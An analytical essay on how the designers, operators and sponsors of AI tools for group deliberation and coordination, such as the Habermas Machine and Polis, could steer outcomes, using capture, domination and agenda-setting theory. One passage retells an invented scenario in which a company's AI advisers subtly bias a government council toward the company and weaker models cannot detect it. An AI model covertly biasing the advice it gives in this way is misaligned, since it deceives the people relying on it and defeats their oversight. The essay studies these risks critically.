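# How designers can capture AI tools for collective deliberation and coordination

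## What AI deliberation and coordination tools do, step by step

People who have to decide something together usually let somebody else run the process, such as a chair, a mediator, a polling firm or the staff of a citizens' assembly (a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate on a public question and make recommendations). Since the early 2010s, software has taken over parts of this work. Some programs collect short opinions from thousands of people and sort the people into camps. Newer ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft a position that a divided group might accept. Others have been proposed that would bargain or settle disputes. All of these are steering tools, meaning AI systems through which a group forms, records or carries out a collective decision.

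Every steering tool has a designer, an operator and a sponsor. The designer decides how the tool works, including its instructions, model and rules. The operator runs it day to day and can change it. The sponsor commissions the process and decides what to do with the result. If a city council hires a consultancy to run a consultation on somebody else's software, these are three different bodies, but one organisation often fills two or all three roles. The choices made in each role can change the outcome, and capture by designers means that the results follow the designers' views or interests instead of the participants'. Following a single question through a tool is the easiest way to see these choices.

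### One question through the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people who disagree can still endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports testing it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions including whether to lower the voting age to 16.

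A group of about five people gets the question. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words, usually with a reason. The members never talk to one another. Professional mediators call this arrangement caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party alone and then puts a proposal to all of them.

A language model uses the opinions to write a batch of candidate group statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example. The candidates differ in wording and in how they combine the opinions. One might support lowering the voting age to 16 on condition that civics lessons improve, while another might keep it at 18 and suggest a trial of voting at 16 in local elections.

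A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on the opinion that member wrote. It would presumably predict that somebody who argued that 16-year-olds pay tax and deserve a say would favour the first of those two statements. The software turns the predictions into one ranking per person and counts the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs and picks the one that does best overall. Under this rule, near-identical candidates do not split the vote, which matters when a single model has written them all.

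This first election therefore has no human voters. Its outcome determines which candidates the group sees, and if 32 went in, no human reads most of them. When the researchers removed parts of the system to measure their effect, the simulated election seemed to contribute most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

The members then vote by rating and ranking the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these real rankings. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The first model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised candidates, which go through the same prediction and vote. At the end, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The round lasts about 15 minutes. Participants in the three main groups preferred the revised statement between 64% and 68% of the time.

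To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write a group statement, with instructions and a generous bonus if their statement won. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were amateurs and had no critique round, so we can infer little from these figures about professional facilitators. The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity and other respects. It met for three one-hour sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that a normal assembly would hear.

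The Habermas Machine remains a research system. It cannot check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and its makers want it embedded in a larger process before anyone uses it for real decisions. They also report that its statements showed no political slant, but *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) disputes that such a design can be neutral.

A public website called Habermolt extends the idea by letting software stand in for the participants as well. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, which are programs that interview a user, keep a written memory of the user's views and join open deliberations on the user's behalf on a schedule. The agents write the opinions, may propose candidate statements and rank them all. A weekly email shows the user one of the agent's recent actions, which the user can correct or withdraw. By May 2026 the site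 had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than those that followed an interview on the topic, although there were only 33 of the latter. In one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, so some of what was counted there probably reflected a language model's habits rather than users' views.

### How Polis maps opinion

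Polis is an open-source web program, in development since 2012, that works without a drafted consensus. Its makers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describe it in *Polis* as a map of opinion for others to act on. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, explains it with an example conversation about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. The sponsor writes some opening statements, such as "Dogs are more loyal". Participants see one statement at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply to each other. Anyone who finds a view missing, such as that rabbits deserve more credit, can add it in up to 140 characters, and other participants then vote on it too.

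The votes fill a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most conversations leave many cells empty because people stop long before they have seen every statement. Across the 119 conversations Gelauff analysed, the median was 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant. Polis drops people with fewer than seven votes and fills the remaining gaps with the average vote on each statement. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises the democratic objection that filling these gaps credits people with attitudes they never expressed.

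A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then reduces the table to two dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as possible. Each participant becomes a point on a map, and people who voted alike land near each other. A clustering method called k-means divides the points into groups by distance. The software tries two, three, four and five groups, but not one. It keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated clusters, once that number has come out best four times in a row.

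The order of the statements matters as well, given how few of them most people see. Polis draws the next statement at random, with a weight of

priority = [ a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5)) ]²

where S is the number of votes the statement has so far, a and p are its estimated rates of agrees and passes, and E measures how strongly it separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements a chance. The first favours popular ones, and by a lot. Polis estimates a as the number of agrees plus one, divided by S plus two, so ten agrees out of ten give 11/12 and ten disagrees out of ten give 1/12. After squaring, the popular statement has 121 times the weight of the unpopular one, if E is the same for both.

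The final report lists the statements that distinguish each group from the others. It can also sort statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree with a statement.

Polis is in regular use. Taiwan's vTaiwan process used it to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb, and Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside its 2022 climate assembly. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, ran the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection, with 33,547 participants, to ask its early supporters what it should stand for. Other platforms of the same generation include Decidim and deliberation.io. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want language models to do more of the work on such sites by prompting people to reflect, summarising thousands of contributions and moderating them.

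Crowd-rated notes on social media are a related tool. In X's Community Notes, users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate them. The system displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

### Facilitators, negotiators and arbitrators

Coordination tools help separate parties make a plan or a bargain and keep to it. Most of them exist only as designs. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a set of them in some detail. Better coordination would also help cartels and coup plotters, so Forethought looks for "defense-favoured" versions, meaning ones that would do more good than harm.

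The AI facilitator, meant for groups of 3 to 300 people, is the tool closest to practical use. It would read the background documents, talk briefly with each person in private, and map where people agree and disagree. It would then identify whose further input is most likely to change that map, go back to those people, and propose a statement or a next step. People would approve or complain, and the cycle would repeat as many times as the decision's importance justifies. Forethought considers this fairly feasible and counts the Habermas Machine as an early version. Facilitation services such as Chord already exist.

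In automated negotiation, each party briefs its own AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator system run by a trusted third party. Suppose a seller would accept 80 for a machine and a buyer would pay 100. Neither wants to reveal their limit, but a mediator that receives both figures in confidence can determine that a deal is possible. However, the seller might do better by claiming a minimum of 95. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, because impossibility theorems imply that preventing this would mean giving up many good deals. High-stakes use would also need better security than anyone can provide today, and delegates that serve their principals' real interests instead of flattering them. For now, Forethought suggests pilots on matters like the office thermostat.

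The AI arbitrator is also a proposal. Two parties would put a clause in their contract that sends disputes to it, and would confirm its interpretation of the terms in advance. If a dispute arose, the system would collect documents and logs, interview both sides, consider the case in light of legal precedent, common morality and each party's perspective, and give a reasoned ruling. It might also release money from escrow automatically. A party that objected could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, then a larger fee for human auditors, and could finally go to court. Forethought estimates that current models can do basic versions of every step up to the ruling. They cannot yet weigh conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and no one can yet verify that such a system is neutral.

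### The chain of decisions

Low and colleagues divide the workings of any deliberative system into three parts: how views enter, how they combine, and how the result changes as views change. A finer division follows the decisions in roughly the order someone has to make them.

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the group is answering, and in what words | Sponsor |
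| Participants | Who gets an invitation, and who gets reminders | Sponsor, sometimes through a recruiter |
| Information | What people read or hear before they answer | Sponsor, or nobody |
| Input | The form an answer can take, and which answers get through | Designer for the form, operator or sponsor for moderation |
| Model | Which model does the work, with what training and instructions | Designer |
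| Combination | The rule that turns many views into one result | Designer |
| Report | What the result shows, and how it describes the group | Designer for the format, sponsor for the published account |
| Later change | New models, rules or instructions once the tool is running | Designer and operator |

DeepMind made nearly all of these decisions in its own experiments, including which questions to ask. A language model drafted the questions from a few examples, and the researchers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. According to a sample fact sheet in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), the Habermas Machine does not give participants information and relies on a separate platform to collect their opinions.

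With Polis, the sponsor usually does some of the operator's work too. Gelauff found that sponsors wrote a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. In 59 of the 115 conversations whose moderation setting is known, new statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them, and Polis does not tell participants whether theirs were approved. The designer's decisions are harder to notice. For instance, Polis automatically records whoever submits a statement as agreeing with it. Using a rough method based on submitters' other votes, Gelauff estimates that about 18% of the statements with enough data came from people who would have disagreed with them.

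The tools that Forethought has only sketched follow the same steps. For an AI arbitrator, the dispute is the question, the contract determines the participants, the evidence is the input, and the ruling is the report. Someone still has to choose the model and decide how to weigh precedent against common morality when they conflict.

A tool can also change later without anyone deciding to change it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug in Polis switched off the weighting formula, so statements appeared in purely random order.

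## What it means for designers to capture such a tool

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. A government sets up an agency to protect the public from an industry, and the agency ends up serving the industry. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was trucking, which by the early 1930s was taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now closely associate his article with it.

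Stigler thought that one could infer a law's purpose from who gained and who lost by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find, since almost any regulation benefits somebody. They call it capture only when an industry has intentionally moved policy consistently away from the public interest and towards its own. Profiting from a rule through luck, a mistake or bureaucratic drift does not count. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy shifted, and evidence that the industry not only had a motive but acted to cause the shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

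### From captured agencies to captured procedures

Regulatory capture involves an agency, an industry that influences it, and a public that loses out. With an AI tool for collective deliberation or coordination, the party that distorts the procedure may be the one that built it, so Carpenter and Moss's standards are hard to apply without changes.

Capture of an agency can appear as a change from its past behaviour, but a tool can favour its maker's views from the first day, so there may be no change to find. There is also no obvious measure of what the tool should have produced. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by the statutes that Congress has passed, so that capture means policy that serves the industry instead of the statute's intent. A consultation has only its participants' views to measure against, and two reasonable voting rules can produce different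 winners from the same ballots. Intent is also hard to establish when a designer makes many small choices for ordinary technical reasons and may not realise that some of them express an opinion.

The definition used here therefore drops both the shift and the intent. Capture by designers means that results follow the interests or views of designers, operators or sponsors rather than those of participants, in a way that participants cannot readily detect or undo. Three tests make this usable:

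1. The swap test: hold the participants' views fixed, replace the designer's preferences with different ones, and see whether the result changes.
2. The notice test: ask whether participants could tell that the designer's preferences affected the result.
3. The undo test: ask whether participants could reverse the effect, for instance by changing the rule or rerunning the process elsewhere.

A tool is captured if the swap changes the result and participants either could not notice the influence or could not undo it. Hidden influence counts even if participants could easily undo it once they knew about it, because until then they have no reason to try.

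Suppose five people have written their opinions on lowering the voting age to 16. One designer favours the change and tells the language model to build on the group's suggestions for reform. Another opposes it and tells the model to start from the present law and note any exceptions people would accept. Both instructions sound neutral. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, testing whether the instructions matter would require running each version many times on the same five opinions. If a statement for lowering the age wins 70 times out of 100 with the first instruction and 40 times with the second, the designer's preference is affecting the result. If the figures are 52 and 49, a difference that small would often occur by chance.

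A second team with opposite views could approximate a swap of the designer's preferences by building a tool from the same brief or rewriting the existing tool's instructions. Because deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, the comparison has to start from the views they held before the process began.

The swap test serves part of the purpose that intent serves in Carpenter and Moss's account of capture. Under this test, a designer who is pleased with a result has not captured the tool if another designer, who hated that result, would have produced the same one.

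### What does not count as capture

The swap test also distinguishes capture from honest errors and random variation. The Polis bug that put statements in random order was an honest error. It probably changed which statements got votes, but a designer with different opinions about the topics would have made the same mistake. Random variation in a model's output isn't capture either, because it doesn't tend to favor anybody's views. However, an error becomes capture if the designers learn about it and leave it in place because they like its effects.

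Participants can also manipulate a tool. A seller who overstates the lowest price they would accept to an AI mediator may get a better deal, regardless of what the mediator's designer wants. This weakness in the design benefits one of the participants.

Outsiders with no legitimate role in a system might seize it by breaking in, whereas designers can act through their ordinary access. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers a company or country that hacks into military AI systems and uses them to stage a coup. The guide also includes an invented scenario that is much closer to capture by designers, in which a company called Apex supplies AI advisers to a powerful US government council. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. The advisers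 subtly favour Apex, and less advanced models cannot detect the bias. This would be an extreme form of capture by designers, because a supplier with no stake in the merger would presumably have provided different advice, and the council cannot notice the difference.

Authority that people knowingly delegate is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, even if she begs for them sooner. Bob can refuse her tonight, but she gave him that power, knows what it is and can take it back tomorrow. Two companies that agree to use an AI arbitrator are in a similar position if they understand how it reaches its rulings and can end the arrangement. But if they do not know that its maker has told it to favour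 large customers, they have not delegated the power to do that.

### Holding the power and using it

An operator who could secretly rewrite a tool's instructions but never does has not captured it, because no result has changed. One might still object to the operator having that power, since Pettit argues that people are dominated when someone holds unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used.

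Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defends the view that freedom is the absence of domination, meaning that nobody else's will controls what you choose. In Isaiah Berlin's view, a choice is free if every option is an open door. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one, since otherwise you get what you want only with the doorkeeper's permission. He calls this standby control, and thinks it makes a choice unfree even if the doorkeeper is kind and never interferes.

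The classic illustration is the slave of a benevolent master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a slave who learns to read the master's moods will suffer less interference, but few people would call that slave freer. Similarly, participants in a consultation might learn which phrases a summarising model tends to keep. More of their views would then appear in the summary, but they would depend as much as before on whoever chose the model.

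An operator therefore dominates by holding the power to steer the tool, and captures it when the results follow the operator's preferences. One can check for domination by looking at who can change the tool and who has to approve the change, but detecting capture requires something like the swap test. A more impartial designer makes capture less likely but still dominates the participants, because the designer can still steer the tool. Reducing domination means limiting what the designer can do or how much people depend on the tool.

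Pettit also counts misrepresentation as a way of interfering with a choice, alongside removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. This suits steering tools, which seldom forbid anything and mostly describe options and summarise opinions. But his theory is about the basic liberties of citizens, so we should be careful about extending it to every online consultation. Domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how easily the other party can interfere. An employee whose contract sends every dispute to the employer's chosen AI arbitrator has much more to fear from the tool's operator than somebody who can close the browser tab on a Polis conversation about pets.

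### The argument that designers can steer

The general worry about designers can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Every procedure needs choices that its participants do not make.
2. Some of these choices change the result.
3. Designers have interests or views of their own.
4. Once people rely on a tool, its designers' choices become hard to reverse.

Conclusion: designers can steer what groups decide.

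Premise 1 is close to certain, because even if participants voted on the rules, somebody would have to choose the rules for that vote. But the number of such choices varies a lot. DeepMind's researchers supplied the questions in their experiments with the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández criticises them for this, but accepts that supplying the questions is not strictly part of the tool and that participants could bring their own.

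The evidence for premise 2 includes an experiment with human moderators that comes close to a swap test. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland 2013), 107 students in a political science class at Yale discussed options for their course requirements in groups of about five, then chose between them in a binding vote. Some moderators stayed neutral, and others argued for an option that the researchers had assigned them at random. With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for one short paper and a final paper, and 83% voted for three short papers. Moderators who argued for the first option raised its support by 20.5 percentage points, and those who argued for the second raised its support by 14 points.

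The overall winners did not change, partly because the researchers had balanced the moderators against each other. Judging by the figures, the less popular option would probably have reached only about 37.5% even if every moderator had pushed for it. A push of that size would decide a close vote but not overturn a large majority. The moderators gave reasons for the options they endorsed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their authority from that of their arguments.

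Some design choices may make little difference. In an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, the researchers selected the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. Palomo Hernández objects that this builds utilitarian ethics into the tool. But he also reports that the researchers think they would have got similar results by maximising the predicted agreement of whoever agreed least. If so, their choice of ethical theory hardly affected the outcome, and one has to test the effects of such choices case by case.

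Premise 3 is true of everybody, so by itself it proves little. Palomo Hernández argues that a socially beneficial use of AI makes the technology seem less risky, that people who see less risk demand less regulation, and that this suits Google. He thinks it would be irresponsible to assume that the designers act in good faith. That seems right as a reason to check their work, but it only establishes a motive, which Carpenter and Moss would not accept as evidence of capture. The motive also does not imply any particular tilt on most questions. Google has no obvious stake in the voting age, for example, but it does have a stake in how a group answers a question about regulating AI, so one would look for a tilt there first.

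Premise 4 is the weakest at present. Many consultations happen only once, and anyone may copy Polis's code. A government department that has built its procedures around a tool, or a company with an arbitration clause in thousands of contracts, would find it much harder to stop using the tool. The conclusion does not strictly need this premise, since a designer can steer a single consultation, but reliance determines how long the steering lasts and how hard it is to stop.

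To steer a result, a designer also has to predict how a change will affect it. A designer who alters a prompt without knowing which way the outcome will move has influence but little control. Tools like the Habermas Machine are built to predict how people will react to a statement. A designer could run several sets of instructions on the group's real opinions and publish the result they prefer, whereas a human chair can't run the same meeting several times and choose among the outcomes.

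The argument establishes that designers hold a power, so in Pettit's terms it is an argument about domination. Determining whether they have used that power in a given case requires separate evidence.

### Is every procedure captured?

One might object that, by this reasoning, every election and committee is captured, because each depends on choices that somebody else made and those choices affect results. The word "captured" would then be useless.

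The premises apply to every procedure, but the tests do not give the same answer for all of them. When a club elects its treasurer by a show of hands, its members understand the rule, can count the hands themselves, and can adopt another rule next year. The chair may have preferred this method, but the members can notice and undo its effects. Pettit suggests a standard for laws that also fits here. People who lose should have reason to think that it was just tough luck, and that the decision did not come from a will hostile or indifferent to them. They can think so if they share equally in control over how decisions are made.

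Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. They suspect that weak capture is common and warn against abolishing agencies over it. The same comparison makes sense for steering tools. A slightly biased summary of 10,000 comments may still serve the public better than comments that no official reads.

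### Are human facilitators any different?

A stronger objection is that human chairs and facilitators hold the same powers and we accept them. The evidence largely supports this. Spada and Vreeland, who ran the Yale experiment, report that at participatory budgeting meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of them saw moderators interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten people. They also discuss a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found that differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in what groups concluded.

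Good facilitators are not neutral either. In *Negotiating Authority in Facilitation Practice*, Westin and Montgomerie (2024) studied two Swedish processes, one on large carnivores and one on forestry. They identify three ways facilitators use power: deciding the order of discussion, framing the issues and drawing conclusions. All three have counterparts in software, such as the order in which Polis shows statements. Westin and Montgomerie accept this authority because a meeting needs someone to structure it. They draw on the political theorist Mark Warren, who holds that authority is democratic if the people under it can question its decisions and get reasons.

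Humans are not impartial either, so the case for treating AI tools differently has to rest on how easily people can notice and undo the influence, and on how far it spreads. In one of the Swedish meetings, a facilitator was presenting a new way to measure a predator population, which would affect the balance of power between conservation and hunting groups. A representative of a non-governmental organisation interrupted to ask where the unfamiliar numbers came from, and the facilitator had to decide whether to carry on or open a discussion. The Yale students could likewise at least hear what their moderator was arguing for. Somebody who reads an AI-written summary at home cannot interrupt it, and may never see the opinions it left out.

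Human facilitators also have different biases, so if a hundred of them each run a small group, many of those biases will partly cancel out. If one model runs all hundred groups with the same instructions, it can push them all the same way.

Software is easier to check than a human chair in one respect. Anyone with access to the model and the original opinions can rerun a tool under different instructions. A meeting can't be rerun the same way with a different chair, because the participants would remember the first one. Software loses this advantage if only the designer has that access.

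### Hard cases

A well-meaning designer may capture a tool without doing anything that participants would resent. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine can only end in an agreed statement, so a group cannot use it to conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. People who value agreement might consider this a kindness. A designer who valued open conflict would have built a tool that could report failure, so if he is right, swapping designers would change the result for some groups. Participants can see that they received a statement, but they may not realise that the process had no other way to end, which would make this a mild case of capture even if the designer meant well.

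Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would exclude an unintended tilt. Here, an unintended tilt counts as capture if it follows the designer's views. For example, a designer may tell a model to leave out "unreasonable" opinions and sincerely regard opposition to a new road as unreasonable. If a model just repeats the same phrase, as Habermolt's agents did, the tilt does not count, although the designers should still fix it. Dropping the intent requirement makes false accusations more likely, which is what Carpenter and Moss worry about. It is therefore better to treat a failed swap test as a reason to change the tool than as proof of misconduct.

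Participants may also approve a rule without understanding it. Suppose the members of a housing cooperative vote to rank proposals by Polis's group-aware consensus score, but few realise that a small group can now sink a proposal that most residents want. Republican philosophers disagree about when power is properly controlled. Some require effective rules that everyone concerned knows. The members don't meet this standard because they know little more than the rule's name. Others require control by the people affected, which the members have if they can return to a simple majority once they see what happened. The vote alone doesn't settle whether the power is properly controlled, but their situation is closer to Andrea's arrangement with Bob if somebody showed them worked examples before the vote and they can change their minds afterwards.

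The last case is AI companies that fund research on democratic input, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done. Palomo Hernández notices that the sample questions DeepMind's researchers wrote for their question generator included horoscopes but not regulating big technology companies. They also included raising taxes on corporations, which a company protecting its own interests would be unlikely to suggest. Funding research does not capture a steering tool, since no group has yet used the tool to decide anything. If the research did make the public less inclined to regulate AI, it would resemble what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which an industry influences how regulators think. Carpenter and Moss would still ask for evidence that the companies intended this and that it harmed the public. If a company uses such a tool to consult the public about rules for its own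 models, however, it sponsors, designs and operates a process whose result affects its business. Only outsiders who can rerun the process could then show that the result does not depend on the company's preferences.

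## Who sets the question and who may set aside the answer

Agenda power is control over which questions and options a group considers, in what order, and which of its answers anyone acts on. A sponsor who fears a certain answer can avoid asking the question that would produce it, or can ask and then decline to act on the answer.

### Keeping issues off the table

The political scientist Robert Dahl made final control of the agenda one of his criteria for a democratic process. In his view, the members of a group must have the last say over which matters they decide. They may let a committee or an official draw up the agenda, as long as they can take the job back.

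Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* applies this criterion to the Habermas Machine, whose participants had no say in the questions they discussed. But Dahl was writing about groups that govern themselves, and nobody acted on the statements that the Habermas Machine's groups produced. The criticism would matter much more if a government used the tool and chose the questions itself.

DeepMind screened out potentially offensive questions, so although the experiments covered divisive subjects such as Brexit and immigration, they probably left out the questions most likely to go badly. A council should not assume that the machine would do as well on its angriest local dispute.

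Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that political scientists, including Dahl, overlooked the power to keep an issue from reaching a vote. Studying only who wins recorded votes will not reveal this power. One of their examples is a professor who plans to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting but stays silent once there. Nobody has overruled the professor, and the minutes show no disagreement. Bachrach and Baratz called such outcomes non-decisions.

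A chatbot's restrictions can also keep some subjects out of the suggestions it collects. Before Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai ran a chatbot that took more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. The party later published some of the code, which contained a list of blocked terms that limited what the chatbot would say on some issues. Wichers could not establish whether the party knew about these specific word restrictions. The chatbot was also subject to limits that Anthropic had set on Claude, the model it ran on. If a voter raised a blocked subject and the chatbot would not discuss it, the party might have received no suggestion about it, and would have had trouble telling whether voters had been blocked or were not interested.

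### How the order of votes can decide the result

Agenda power can also work on a list of options that is complete. Suppose three people have to choose between A, B and C, and rank them like this:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of 2 and 3. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

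Now suppose a chair puts two options to a vote, then matches the winner against the third. If the chair starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, A wins in the end, and if the chair starts with C against A, B does. The option held back until last wins each time, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose the result.

Voters who know the order and each other's rankings can resist. If the first vote is A against B, voter 1 can foresee that A would go on to lose to C, which voter 1 likes least. Voter 1 can vote for B instead, which helps B win the first round and then beat C. The chair's power therefore depends on voters backing the option they prefer in each round without looking ahead.

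Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that the problem can be much worse when there are many options. His theorem covers options that vary on at least two scales, such as a tax rate and a level of spending. It assumes that every voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it, that a simple majority decides each vote between two options, and that nobody votes strategically. If every option would lose to some other option, whoever controls the sequence of proposals can lead the group from any option to any other, including one that nearly everybody dislikes. This can't happen with only one scale, because the middle voter's favorite option will defeat all the others.

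Dividing money gives a feel for how this works, although it is not exactly McKelvey's setting. Three people start with shares of £34, £33 and £33, and the third person controls the proposals:

1. The chair proposes £50, £50 and nothing. The first two people gain, so it passes.
2. The chair proposes £60, nothing and £40. The first and third gain, so it passes.
3. The chair proposes nothing, £10 and £90. The second and third gain, so it passes.

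The first two people would now happily go back to the even split, but the chair closes the meeting.

Some political scientists, above all William Riker, took results like McKelvey's to show that majority decisions are often arbitrary. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that voting cycles are rare in practice. He re-examined the historical votes Riker had used as examples and argued that they offered poor evidence of cycles. If Mackie is right, holding an option back until last will seldom work, because an option that can beat each of the others will win wherever it comes in the order.

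But much agenda power doesn't depend on a cycle. A designer can leave an option off the list, or defeat a clear majority favourite by changing how the options are grouped.

### Steering a group that has a clear favourite

In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

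Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, argue that the way a group sorts its options for adoption or elimination largely determines what it chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. They support this with an application to a real decision and several series of experiments. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, claim more cautiously that within some range of circumstances it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not yet know the limits of that range.

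An invented example shows how grouping can do this. Nine members must decide how many planes to buy. Four want five planes, two want seven and three want nine. Those who want five or nine have seven as their second choice, and those who want seven prefer five to nine. In head-to-head votes, seven planes would beat five by 5 to 4 and nine by 6 to 3, so there is no cycle and seven is the natural winner.

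If the chair first asks whether to buy more than five planes, the members vote yes by five to four, and seven then beats nine. But the chair could instead start by asking whether to buy seven planes or some other number. If members vote for the side that includes their favourite, they reject seven planes by seven votes to two, and five then beats nine. Both opening questions look like sensible ways to narrow the choice.

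Nearly forty years later, Plott and Brian Merlob tested a more elaborate version in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (2017). They recruited 20 students at the California Institute of Technology and split them into two groups of ten. Each group had to choose one of 15 options, labeled A to O. The researchers gave each student a ranking of the options and paid them according to it, from $2.50 if the group chose their top option down to $0.17 for the bottom one. Option A would have beaten any other option in a straight vote. Option O was last in every ranking and was the default if a group failed to decide.

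For each trial, the researchers picked a target and tried to make the group choose it without changing the options or anyone's ranking. They split the group into two subcommittees of five and gave each subcommittee seven options plus the default. Each subcommittee chose one of its options by majority vote, and then all ten students voted between the two winners.

In six trials the target was K, which loses to A by six votes to four in the whole group. The researchers put three of the four students who preferred K to A in the same subcommittee and put both options on its list. Two of the three liked K best. The third preferred four other options, but the researchers had assigned those options to the other subcommittee. K therefore had a three-to-two majority over every other option on the first subcommittee's list. The researchers set up the other subcommittee to choose N, which K beats by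 six votes to four in the whole group. K won all six trials.

Across all five targets, the group chose what the researchers wanted in 27 of 30 trials. Option A, the majority's favourite, won once.

In a second version, each subcommittee had a chairman, and only the chairman could second a proposal to replace the current one. The targets were now options that a chairman liked best. The designer needed less information, just the chairman's favourite, but the method worked in only 10 of 30 trials. A chairman could block proposals but could not make a majority accept one, so several outcomes were often possible.

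Plott and Merlob's questionnaire only partly supports their statement that participants thought the mechanism was fair. In it, 55% of the students called the first version fair and 80% thought its results accurately reflected people's preferences. For the version with a chairman, the figures were 15% and 25%. The students seem to have objected to one person having a visible privilege and overlooked how the researchers had assigned people and options, which steered them far more reliably. But they all tried the chairman version second, so the contrast with the first version may have made it look worse.

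Few real committees would be so easy to steer. The researchers knew all the students' rankings because they had assigned them, the students could not talk, and nearly all of the students' proposals followed their rankings without strategy. Plott and Merlob warn that informal coordination between subcommittees could ruin the designer's plan.

A steering tool could come closer to these laboratory conditions than a committee does. The Habermas Machine, for instance, keeps participants apart and predicts their rankings. A designer who divided a thousand participants into small groups and gave each group a different list would have the tools that Plott and Merlob had. I know of no designer who has done this. Assigning people to groups at random would remove much of the danger.

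### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, a published document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI held agenda power from the first prompt to the final text. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of the process.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could write in their own language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec. It showed each person 5 to 20 prompts it had selected in advance, mostly on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal answer. Each prompt came with four answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, rated some ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote criteria of their own.

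Asking about examples is easier on participants than giving them a long rulebook to read, but the designers could also have asked about rules. In February 2025 OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules along with model behaviour.

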